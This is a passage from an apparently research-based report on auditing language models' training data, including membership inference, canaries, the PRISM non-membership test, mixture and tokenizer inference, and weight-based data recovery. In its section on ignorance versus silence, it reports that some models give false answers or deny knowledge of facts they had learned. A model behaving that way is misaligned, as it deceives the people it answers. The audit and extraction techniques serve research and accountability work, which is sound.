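*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that none of these tests can give convincing evidence against a commercial developer. To trust an accusation, a court would need to know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag the essays if the developer had trained the same model without them. Outsiders can't measure that rate directly because they lack the corpus and the money to retrain the model many times without the essays.

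Running the test on other documents with the existing model doesn't establish how often it would wrongly flag a particular document. Suppose that a model trained without a certain essay would have a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on chance events in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen document. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly accuse the developer of training on the essay half the time, but it would produce no false alarms on the other documents.

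One proposed remedy is to compare documents from just before and just after the model's training cutoff, because topics have had little time to change. Zhang and colleagues object that a developer may have crawled a particular site long before the official cutoff, so none of the site's documents from just before the cutoff would be in the corpus. The method also can't test older documents, and published cutoff dates are not always accurate.

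Unpublished drafts have a subtler problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from options that included Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without any of her books would still predict "Harry Potter" more easily than "Leo Osborne", because the published name appears in reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. Similarly, a model trained without a famous essay against rent control may have been trained on hundreds of newspaper articles that repeat its arguments and best lines. The model would then predict the essay more easily than its drafts, even though the developer had removed the original. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already found, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, that the tests often flag documents that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that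 were.

Banaei and colleagues are more optimistic about testing collections of documents, and write that a few dozen documents can support a claim about a corpus. Their experiment supports this when the documents used in training were chosen at random and the tester has a close reference model. Outside auditors have neither advantage, so a positive result can justify asking the developer for its records but is too weak to establish what the developer did.

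### What random canaries change

Auditors can calculate the false-positive rate if the data owner prepared for the test before publication. A canary is a random string that the owner inserts into a document, for example as hidden text on a web page. Suppose the owner picks one string at random from a set of 1,000 and publishes only that one. The auditor later ranks all 1,000 by their loss under the model. If the model's training data did not depend on the choice, the published string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it ranks among the best k strings is therefore at most

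k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible strings. A place in the top ten would happen by chance no more than 1% of the time. The calculation needs no reference model and no assumptions about how the developer trained the target. It does require that nobody quotes or reacts to the string, which is why random characters work better than an invented fact.

A canary can't help an auditor who starts after the developer has crawled the web. It also has to survive the developer's processing. Extraction software may drop hidden text, and a language model used to rewrite the page may well drop a meaningless string. A missing canary therefore doesn't show that the developer left the page out. Other marks that data owners plant, such as statistical watermarks in the wording, also depend on a random choice made in advance.

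Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But most training documents can't be extracted this way. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training documents that LiRA had identified most confidently, and estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

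### Looking for a curated corpus

An auditor investigating curation has to guess which texts the developer favored. Copyright holders have an easier task because they know their own books and can supply drafts. The auditor could test texts from a think tank, a newspaper or an official source, as phrase-completion tests have done with Chinese state media. A negative result for one collection does not rule out the thousands of others that could have produced the same slant.

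Rewriting makes the search harder, because the text in the corpus may no longer match any public version. A change of format alone weakens the signal. Banaei and colleagues trained their model on papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and tested it on text taken from PDF versions of the same papers. The effect was about 35% as large as with the original files, with a wide margin of error. Using a language model to change both the wording and the argument would probably weaken the signal further. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased document can keep its sensitive information without matching the training text.

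Synthetic text can mislead the auditor in the opposite direction. For example, an auditor might test whether a new Grok model was trained on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok wrote. The model would probably find the articles easy to predict even if it had not been trained on them, because its predecessor wrote them in a similar style. The auditor would therefore need to compare them with unpublished Grok articles rather than human-written articles on the same subjects. A positive result might also mean only that xAI's ordinary web crawl had collected the encyclopedia's public pages.

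Upsampling should be easier to detect, since repetition strengthens the signal. In the OLMo experiment, the effect of including a scientific paper grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These rates are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher numbers of copies.

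Inferring the number of copies from the signal would still be hard. Documents from early in midtraining had a large effect at first, but at most 21% of the measured peak remained at the end. Later documents had a smaller initial effect because the model was learning more slowly, but more of it remained. These differences almost cancelled out in this experiment. With another training schedule, one late copy might leave as strong a signal as several early ones. The auditor would also need documents known to have appeared exactly once, and a reference model much closer to the target than any that outsiders normally have.

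An auditor who knew for certain that a text was in the corpus would still know little about why it was there. A large web crawl will include essays against rent control unless someone removes them, and it will usually include essays in favor too. Even if the auditor finds both sets of essays in the corpus, the developer could have repeated one set five times. Finding a private archive that no crawler can reach is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice, because the developer must have made an effort to obtain it. But the developer may have bought the archive for its legal or economic data without considering the views on rent control it contained.

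## Testing whether texts or viewpoints were left out

A developer can also slant a model by leaving text out, and membership tests are poorly suited to detecting omissions. A negative result can mean either that the developer excluded a collection or that the test was too weak to detect it. Shetty, Haque and colleagues applied the dataset inference procedure of Maini and colleagues to five collections on which they had trained a small model (*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, 2026). The procedure detected two, so an auditor who took a negative result as proof of exclusion would have been wrong about the other three.

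Suppose an auditor thinks a developer is equally likely to have used or excluded the think tank's 400 essays against rent control. If the test detects 40% of the collections a developer used and wrongly flags 5% of those it didn't, a negative result lowers the probability of use only from 50% to 39%. To show exclusion, the auditor needs a test that gives a positive result when the text is absent.

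### How PRISM works

Shetty and colleagues propose such a non-membership test, called PRISM. It relies on the fact that documents that are hard for one language model to predict tend to be hard for others. An essay full of rare names and legal terms, for example, is hard for most models. If neither of two models was trained on the 400 essays, the order of the essays from easiest to hardest will therefore be much the same for both. Training a model on the essays changes that order, because the hardest essays become easier by the largest amount. PRISM measures difficulty with Min-K%++, the score based on a document's least expected tokens.

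The researchers first checked this idea on Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters. They continued its training on about 6 billion tokens, including Wikipedia articles it had not seen. Before this extra training, its ranking of the articles had a correlation of 0.84 with that of a larger Pythia model that had not seen them either. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.25. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

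With a real target, the auditor sees only one correlation. A value of 0.5 could mean that the target trained on the essays or that the two models differ in other ways. PRISM therefore adds a second comparison:

1. The auditor picks a reference model that has not seen the collection.
2. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of it on the collection while also training the copy to imitate the target's token probabilities. The copy stands in for a version of the target that had trained on the collection. This step minimises (1 − λ) · CE + λτ² · KL, where CE is the copy's loss on the text, KL is the distance between its probabilities and the target's, λ is the weight on imitation and τ smooths the probabilities. The researchers used λ = 0.7 and τ = 2.
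3. The auditor ranks the documents by their Min-K%++ scores under all three models.
4. The auditor calculates Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(copy, target), where ρ is the rank correlation.
5. The auditor draws 10,000 random samples from the collection, each as large as the collection itself and allowing repeats, and recalculates Δ for each. If Δ is above zero in more than about 95% of the samples, the auditor concludes that the target did not train on the collection.

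The target model should rank the essays more like the copy does if it was trained on them, and more like the untouched reference model does if it wasn't.

### Results and errors

Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on four Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using eight collections that none of the models had trained on, including arXiv papers, court opinions and Enron emails. PRISM correctly ruled out training on the collection in all 32 cases, and about 150 documents were enough for a stable result. For the further-trained Pythia-410m, PRISM never ruled out any of the eight collections the model had trained on. When the researchers tested that model on unseen text from the same eight sources, PRISM ruled out training on the text from seven and was inconclusive on PubMed medical papers.

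However, PRISM only narrowly avoided a wrong result. Δ was slightly above zero on five of the eight collections that the model had trained on, which points towards the wrong conclusion. For the arXiv papers, Δ was 0.054 with 500 documents. If twice as many documents had given the same Δ, PRISM would have wrongly indicated that the model had not trained on those papers.

PRISM's results also depend on the choice of reference model. With references of 70 million or 160 million parameters, it wrongly cleared the trained model on three of the four collections tested. Auditors of frontier models face a similar problem, because the open models whose training data they can inspect are much smaller than their targets. With a reference of 410 million parameters, PRISM correctly cleared a target of 6.9 billion that hadn't seen the text. But the only target that had trained on the collections was small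 and had a larger reference model, so the experiments don't show how often PRISM would wrongly clear a large model when using a small reference.

The imitation weight λ also had to exceed 0.6 to avoid wrong clearances. The researchers found this threshold using models whose training history they knew, but an auditor doesn't know the target's history. PRISM also needs the target's probabilities for every possible next token, which only some commercial interfaces provide. It assumes that the developer used either the whole collection or none of it, which would be false if a viewpoint classifier had discarded 300 of the 400 essays.

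### Finding a clean reference model for old text

Dates can show whether a reference model was trained on a recent text. A model whose training data ends in 2023 cannot have been trained on an essay published in 2025. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM suits text that appeared after open language models became widely available.

The auditor can't rely on dates to find a reference model that wasn't trained on a 1970s pamphlet copied by hundreds of websites. The auditor could search for the pamphlet in the corpus of a model whose training data is public, but would have to find excerpts, translations and close paraphrases as well as exact copies. The auditor could also train a new reference model on text without the pamphlet, but could probably afford only a small one, the kind that produced wrong clearances. If the auditor unknowingly uses a reference model that was trained on the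 pamphlet, the result is hard to predict. If the target was trained on it too, the two models might rank the pamphlet's passages similarly, which could lead PRISM to clear the target.

Copying also makes it less clear what it means to leave a text out, because membership tests react to near-duplicates too, as *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) confirms. A developer might delete the think tank's website from the corpus but keep 40 reposts of its best-known essay. A copyright owner may care which copy the developer used, but an auditor looking for curation cares whether the model was trained on the essay's content, so the auditor should count the essay as excluded only if the reposts are missing too.

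### Telling ignorance from silence

PRISM requires access to the documents. An auditor who suspects that a developer filtered out a whole subject can instead look for gaps in the model's knowledge, but its answers may not reveal everything it learned. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes "feigned ignorance", in which a model's answers deny knowledge of well-established facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally correct ones. The corpus must therefore have contained the facts.

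Four kinds of test help to separate the two explanations.

| Test | Model that never learned the material | Model that learned it but withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, repeated many times | Consistently wrong or vague | Refusals or false answers, with some correct ones |
| Choosing the right answer from several | Close to chance | Often above chance |
| The same questions with the source text supplied | Mostly correct | May still refuse or fail |
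| Fine-tuning on related text | Learns slowly, as with new material | Recovers quickly |

Researchers need models with a known filter to learn what real ignorance looks like. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to the misuse of biology. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, so an auditor who relied on standard benchmarks would not have noticed the filter. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

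Open questions are the easiest test to run, but also the easiest to misread, because a model can fail to recall a fact it has encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. Frontier models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to reliably recall roughly 26% to 34% of them when asked directly, and still missed 11% to 12% when allowed to reason first. Recall was worst for obscure facts. For the least-read fifth of pages, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those.

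A model that can't answer a question about who founded a small tenants' union may still have been trained on text about the founder. The auditor should also give the model the start of an article about the union and check whether it completes the text with the founder's name. Failing this completion test is stronger evidence that the training data left the founder out, though the failure could still be due to the model's size. Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts tested at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. The auditor therefore needs a reference model of similar size, and control facts that are equally obscure but unrelated to housing.

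Recognition questions, which ask a model to pick the answer from a list, avoid part of the recall problem. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to produce an answer when a question reversed the order in which the source presented a fact, but had no such trouble recognizing the answer in a list. But a model can score well on these questions without knowing the subject. In the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when chance was 25%. In one version of the test, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another, they had the model score each answer separately so that it could not compare them, and the models trained on filtered data scored at chance.

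Supplying the text more clearly separates ignorance from suppression after pretraining. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models in which the researchers had suppressed the same knowledge after pretraining did badly even with the passage. An auditor could ask a model about the history of a rent strike, first without a page on the subject and then with one. If the model answers well only with the page, that fits ignorance, but it doesn't rule out milder post-training that discourages the model from giving the information from memory but lets it summarise a text it has been given.

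Measuring relearning speed requires more access, because the auditor has to fine-tune the model. The filtered models resisted relearning through about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as models with suppressed knowledge. Fine-tuning the suppressed models even on unrelated text brought back much of what the researchers had suppressed. Comparing relearning speed across subjects can mislead if the fine-tuning texts differ in form. In experiments with invented facts, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that suppressed content came back more readily after training on sentences with a similar structure than after training on the same topic. The auditor should therefore use the same sentence patterns in the texts on rent strikes and the texts on the control subject.

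With the weights, an auditor can also look for knowledge without relying on the answers. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, put many questions about a subject to a model, then repeated them with the identifying names replaced. Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves roughly what the names contributed:

Δv = h(question) − h(question with names replaced)

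In all ten models tested, averages of these differences over batches of questions pointed in similar directions when the questions were about Harry Potter, and in widely varying directions when they were about authors whom other researchers had invented. But a world-famous character and invented people are extreme cases. An auditor would usually be asking about something in between, such as a real tenants' leader whom the corpus mentions a few times. Peleg and colleagues say that there is no certain standard of ignorance to test against, because training a model from scratch without a given concept costs too much. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released come close to such a standard, and would make a harder test.

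### What refusals reveal

Refusals are easier to count than gaps in knowledge, but they usually reflect post-training more than the corpus. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mapped the subjects that several models decline to discuss. Refusals were largely the same across models for illegal activities and differed most for politics. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused questions that Llama-3.3-70B answered on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship. DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, so a filter on the pretraining corpus can't explain the difference.

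Refusals can also appear or disappear without any change in the pretraining data. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned a version of the DeepSeek model to remove its censorship. At full precision, the model answered the political questions, but many refusals returned after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Perplexity was serving the quantized version to customers until it fixed the problem in April 2025. An auditor who tested only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Rager and colleagues add that their method can't be used to determine whether a developer trained a refusal on purpose or the model generalised it from other data.

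A model that rarely refuses may still have had texts or viewpoints filtered out of its pretraining data. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats explicit refusals as "hard" censorship and sets aside softer forms, such as selective framing and historical revisionism, because they don't show up as refusals. Filtering out a viewpoint would most likely produce these softer forms.

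### Why a missing viewpoint is harder to see

Removing a small number of documents can keep a model from learning a fact. If a developer removes every page that names the founder of a tenants' union, the model has no other source for the name. Arguments are harder to remove because the people who reject them also describe them. If a developer removes every article in favour of rent control, the corpus will still contain papers in which economists write that "supporters say it prevents displacement" before they disagree, news reports that quote tenants at a hearing, and textbooks that summarise both sides. The model will still produce a reasonable list of arguments for rent control when asked, so it will pass the tests for missing knowledge.

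O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from few documents, and works less well for tendencies because a model can show them without any precise knowledge. Earlier studies had found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which removing text had less effect than adding it, also suggests that filtering is less effective for tendencies. A viewpoint involves both knowledge and propensity. It depends partly on specific evidence, which a filter can remove, and partly on a stance, which a model can piece together from what the viewpoint's critics write.

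An auditor should check the quality of a model's arguments as well as their presence. A model that saw the case for rent control mostly in rebuttals might summarize it in one line, name few studies and leave the usual objections unanswered, while giving the opposing case in detail. The auditor can ask both the model and a reference model for the best case on each side, remove the models' names, and have housing specialists from both camps rate how specific and convincing the answers are. The reference model is needed because the published literature may itself be more detailed on one side.

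With grey-box access, the auditor could also measure how well the target predicts newly published essays on each side:

D = [L(target, for) − L(reference, for)] − [L(target, against) − L(reference, against)]

Here L is a model's average loss on the essays for or against rent control. Suppose the target's losses are 2.70 on essays in favour and 2.50 on essays against, and the reference model's are 2.55 and 2.52. The target's loss is 0.15 higher than the reference model's on supportive essays and 0.02 lower on critical ones, so D is 0.17. This means the target predicts supportive essays less well, relative to critical ones, than the reference model does. Using new essays avoids the question of whether either model memorised them. But D would also be positive if the developer had kept every supportive essay in the training data and repeated the critical ones five times. A positive D would therefore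 show an imbalance, but not that anything was missing. The measure would need testing on models with a known viewpoint filter before anyone relied on it.

### Innocent causes of a gap

Even a well-established gap doesn't show that someone objected to the missing text. In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue that routine business decisions, such as paywalls, restrictions on crawlers, commercial arrangements and product choices, now shape what AI systems draw on, and that each may be sensible or unremarkable on its own.

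Publishers make many of the decisions that keep texts out of pretraining data. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines how news publishers have responded to AI, including by telling AI companies' crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for crawlers. If the newspapers that do this lean one way politically, the remaining news will lean the other way. Paywall design also affects what a crawler can collect. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that publishers such as National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer send the full text to the reader's browser and cover it with a pop-up, so software can still read it. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg withhold the text until the reader logs in. A crawler could therefore collect a city newspaper's housing coverage but miss the financial press for purely technical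 reasons.

Licensing can fill some gaps while leaving others. Reddit has sold access to its users' posts to OpenAI and Google, for a reported $60 million to $70 million each. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction, subject to approval, for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. Klonick and DiResta point out that a working company would never sell such records, so the business correspondence that reaches AI developers may come disproportionately from companies that failed. Outdated sources can also leave gaps. Grokipedia appears to have stopped updating its articles in April 2026, so a model trained on it could lack information about later events even if nobody filtered it out.

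Web search can also create an apparent gap in an app's answers. Reddit's share of the sources cited by ChatGPT's search fell from 3.8% to about 0.5% in August 2026, and nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why. An auditor who noticed that tenants' stories had vanished from the answers might have blamed the pretraining data.

The developer's own filters can also remove a viewpoint by accident. A quality classifier that scores polished prose higher will discard a tenants' newsletter full of typing errors and keep a bank's housing report. A safety blocklist that deletes any page with two or more forbidden words may remove accounts of violent evictions. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how much, so an auditor can't allow for these effects in advance.

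Comparing what a model has learned from different texts in the same source can help explain a gap. A paywall or a blocked crawler removes everything on a site, including its sport and restaurant reviews. If a model can answer questions about a newspaper's restaurant reviews but not its editorials in favour of rent control, and the two were equally open to crawlers and equally widely copied, then the newspaper's access rules can't explain the gap. If the model can also answer questions about the same newspaper's editorials against rent control, a quality filter is an unlikely explanation too, since the same editors produced both. This pattern would be a good reason to ask the developer what its classifiers select for, though an inaccurate classifier could still have produced it by accident, for example by treating the language of tenants' campaigns as a sign of spam.

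## Estimating what the corpus was made of

Tests for particular texts or gaps depend on the auditor guessing what the developer added or removed. An auditor without a good guess can instead estimate the corpus's overall make-up, such as how much of it was news, books or code, and how the developer filtered its web pages. This works to some extent because filtering leaves traces in the text, and a model trained on that text reproduces them.

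### Traces of the filter

C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb are public datasets for training language models. All three come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web, and their makers removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier with 160 million parameters to tell the datasets apart. It identified the right dataset for 75% of unseen passages, compared with 33% for random guessing. On an easier version with only C4 and FineWeb, the classifier got 87% right, while two machine-learning researchers got 63%.

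The classifier used several features. Removing line breaks, bullets and lists lowered its accuracy on C4 and FineWeb to 72%, and a simpler classifier that used only word counts reached 63%. Some traces come from a single tool. For example, the software that extracted the text for another dataset, DCLM-Baseline, often left blank lines between sentences.

These traces carry over into models. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, one trained only on RefinedWeb, one only on DCLM-Baseline and one only on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational pages. They prompted each model with a single token to generate text. A classifier trained on the datasets identified the source of 89.2% of the generated passages, compared with 89.8% of passages from the datasets. An auditor can therefore recognise a filtering process from a model's output if text from the same process is public.

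With grey-box access, the auditor can also check how well the target predicts each public dataset. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. In Mansour and Heckel's experiments, a small model trained on RefinedWeb had a perplexity of 35 on unseen RefinedWeb text, compared with 46 for one trained on C4. But a model may predict another dataset better than the one it trained on. The model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 34 on FineWeb and 30 on RedPajama-V2, which is easier to predict. The auditor again needs reference models to account for differences in how predictable the datasets are.

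### From traces to shares

Most corpora combine several sources. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as a list of weights, one per domain, that sum to 1. Each weight is the probability of drawing the next training text from that domain, so a small source that the developer repeats often can have a large weight.

An auditor can estimate these weights in five steps:

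1. List the likely domains and collect public text from each.
2. Train a classifier to tell the domains apart.
3. Have the target write a few thousand passages, each starting from a random token or a neutral prompt.
4. Classify the passages and count how many fall in each domain.
5. Correct the counts for the classifier's known errors.

Mansour and Heckel tried the first four steps on two models with 1.3 billion parameters, both trained by Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023). According to their paper, *SlimPajama-DC*, the first model's corpus was 75.8% Common Crawl, 9.1% code from GitHub, 7.9% books and 7.3% Wikipedia. The second model's corpus had seven sources, including C4. The estimates were close to the true shares for most domains, but the classifier misclassified some Common Crawl text as C4. A classifier for all seven sources assigned almost none of the first model's output to arXiv or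 StackExchange, neither of which was in that model's corpus. The procedure can therefore show that a whole type of text is missing, if the type is distinctive enough.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, added the fifth step. Let C(i, j) be the average probability that the classifier gives to domain j when the text really comes from domain i. If the model's output contains the domains in shares π(i), the classifier should report

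observed share of j = Σ π(i) · C(i, j)

The auditor measures C on public text and finds the corrected shares that best fit the observed ones. For example, suppose a classifier recognises 70% of book passages and mistakes 10% of web passages for books. If it labels 13% of a model's output as books, the corrected share is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 5%.

The table gives the true and estimated shares for two models from the Allen Institute's OLMo series. Luo and colleagues worked out the details of their method using earlier OLMo models before testing it on OLMo 3.

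| Domain | OLMo 1B, true | OLMo 1B, estimated | OLMo 3, true | OLMo 3, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1% | 84.0% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| GitHub code | 13.4% | 12.9% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Books | 0.2% | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.04% | 8.3% |
| arXiv papers | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| StackExchange | 2.9% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Luo and colleagues score an estimate by the share of the mixture it assigns to the right domain. Their method scores 94% on OLMo 1B and 86% on OLMo 3. These scores are less impressive than they look, because web pages make up most of both corpora. Assuming that OLMo 3 had the same mixture as OLMo 1B would have scored 88%, though the same guess for OLMo 2 would have scored 84%, below the method's 89%. The method also makes large errors on small domains. For OLMo 3, it overestimated Wikipedia's share by a factor of about 200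 and missed nearly three-quarters of the books.

The result also depends on the prompt. On OLMo 1B, the method scored 94% with neutral prompts but 23% with prompts that asked for explanatory text. On Amber, another open model, it scored 79% with neutral prompts and 92% with conversational ones. Luo and colleagues could compare prompts because they knew the true mixtures. An auditor of an undisclosed corpus would get different estimates from different prompts and could not tell which was closest to the true mixture.

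### Post-training and synthetic text

The correction assumes that the classifier labels a model's imitation of a domain as it would label real text from that domain. Post-training makes this less true. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell RefinedWeb from DCLM-Baseline. It was right 99.0% of the time on the datasets themselves, 97.4% on the output of base models trained on them, and 89.1% on the output of instruction-tuned versions of those models.

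That is accurate enough to recognise which of the two datasets a model was trained on, but not to estimate a small share. If the errors are split evenly between the two datasets, the classifier will label 11% of the output of an assistant trained only on RefinedWeb as DCLM-Baseline. An auditor who corrects for the 1% error rate on the original text will conclude that about 10% of the corpus came from DCLM-Baseline, which the developer never used. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that heavy post-training may also distort their estimates, so the method suits released base models best.

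Synthetic text in the corpus causes a different problem. The classifier must assign every passage to a domain on its list, so if a developer added a million machine-written news articles, it would count the target model's imitations of them as web text or news. Adding a "synthetic" category wouldn't help much, because everything the target writes is machine-written, whatever its corpus contained, and a classifier can distinguish real RefinedWeb text from a model's imitation of it about 90% of the time.

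An auditor may still recognise which model wrote the synthetic text by its style. Mansour and Heckel could generally tell the answers of leading chatbots apart, but they found GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 unusually hard to distinguish on prompts from OpenHermes, a public fine-tuning dataset. They take this as a hint that DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. An auditor can use such a match to infer where some of the text may have come from, but can learn little from it about the opinions in that text.

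### Rewritten corpora

Musk said he planned to have Grok rewrite the corpus. An experiment by Mansour and Heckel gives some direct evidence on whether an auditor could still recognise the sources after such a rewrite. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages from C4 and FineWeb under three sets of instructions, then trained a new classifier on each rewritten version to tell the two datasets apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

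| Text | Accuracy, C4 against FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten freely, without unnecessary formatting | 66.0% |

Rewording the text therefore does not remove all traces of the original filtering. Even 66% accuracy on single passages would be enough for an auditor who knew that all the passages came from the same one of the two datasets. The majority verdict on 100 independent passages would be right more than 99% of the time.

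Outside auditors would have a harder task because the classifiers learned from text that the same model had rewritten under the same instructions, and an auditor would have to guess both the model and the instructions. Mansour and Heckel also classified the rewritten passages directly, without training a language model on them, so it is unclear how much of the remaining signal would reach a model's output.

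The experiment offers no direct evidence on detecting a rewritten viewpoint, because all three instructions required GPT-4o-mini to keep the content accurate. A closer test would rewrite the same pages twice, once neutrally and once to favour a position, and test whether a classifier could tell the versions apart. The classifier might do well on pages about rent control if the slanted versions repeatedly used phrases such as "price ceiling". But if only those pages differed, the two versions of the corpus would be nearly identical, and a random sample of the model's output would rarely mention rent control. An auditor could run this test cheaply on public text, then train small models on each version to see whether the difference carries over to their output.

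### What a tokenizer records

Developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate their costs. They usually build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting list of merges shows which pairs were most common in the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination common in program code and rare in prose.

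Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference Attack*, showed how to estimate a mixture from this list. They count pairs in sample text from each category, such as English prose or Python code, and look for shares α(i) that explain the order of the merges. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer merged should have been at least as common as any other:

Σ α(i) · c(i, merged pair) ≥ Σ α(i) · c(i, other pair)

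Here c(i, pair) is how often the pair occurs in category i after all the earlier merges. Suppose, for example, that a semicolon and line break occur together 9,000 times per million tokens of code and never in prose, while "wh" occurs 1,000 times in code and 3,000 times in prose. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, code must have made up at least 27% of the sample. Each merge adds more limits like this, which together narrow the range of possible shares.

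The estimate describes the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the pretraining corpus. Shen and colleagues used one tokenizer for all their models, although GitHub code made up 24% of one corpus and none of another. The merge list therefore could not have revealed this difference. Developers also reuse tokenizers across generations. The post *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct* notes that GPT-3 and GPT-J use GPT-2's tokenizer. That tokenizer includes tokens for odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which were apparently common in GPT-2's training text but missing from the later models' more curated data. GPT-3 had trouble repeating these strings and behaved strangely when asked about them.

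An auditor could look for tokens that the model handles as if it had never been trained on them. Such a token suggests that the developer removed some text between building the tokenizer and training the model. But this works only for strings common enough to have received their own token, and it is unlikely to reveal the removal of text made up of ordinary words such as "rent", which appear in almost any corpus. The tokenizer also contains no trace of text that the developer added or repeated after building it.

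### Working back from the weights

With white-box access, an auditor can look for public text that would have changed a model's weights in the way its training did. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, developed a method for this called SELECT, which needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each document x in a large public collection, let g(x) be the direction in which a small training step on x would push the weights. SELECT picks a set of documents that gives a high value of

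Σ g(x) · (θ(after) − θ(before))

where θ stands for the weights. The sum is large when training on the chosen documents would push the model the same way as the real fine-tuning did.

Morris and colleagues tested SELECT by training new models on the documents it chose. In one test, they used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages, labeled by the fine-tuned model, was 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 80% with 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT, compared with 88% with the real data. In another test, with web documents and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity was 3.3 with random documents, 2.3 with documents chosen by SELECT, and 2.0 with the real data.

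The documents SELECT chose worked almost as well as the originals but did not resemble them much. In the Llama test, the measured distance from the real documents was 1.329 for SELECT's choices and 1.331 for a random selection. An auditor should therefore treat the chosen documents as substitutes with a similar effect. If SELECT picked economics papers to explain a model's opposition to rent control, the developer might have used landlords' newsletters instead.

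Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate shares rather than picking documents. WARP constructs 15 intermediate models on a straight line between the starting weights and the fine-tuned ones:

θ(t) = (1 − a(t)) · θ(before) + a(t) · θ(after)

with a(t) between 0 and 1. At each point, it measures how strongly sample texts from each category would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights. A small neural network then converts these measurements into shares. To train that network, the researchers fine-tuned many models on known mixtures.

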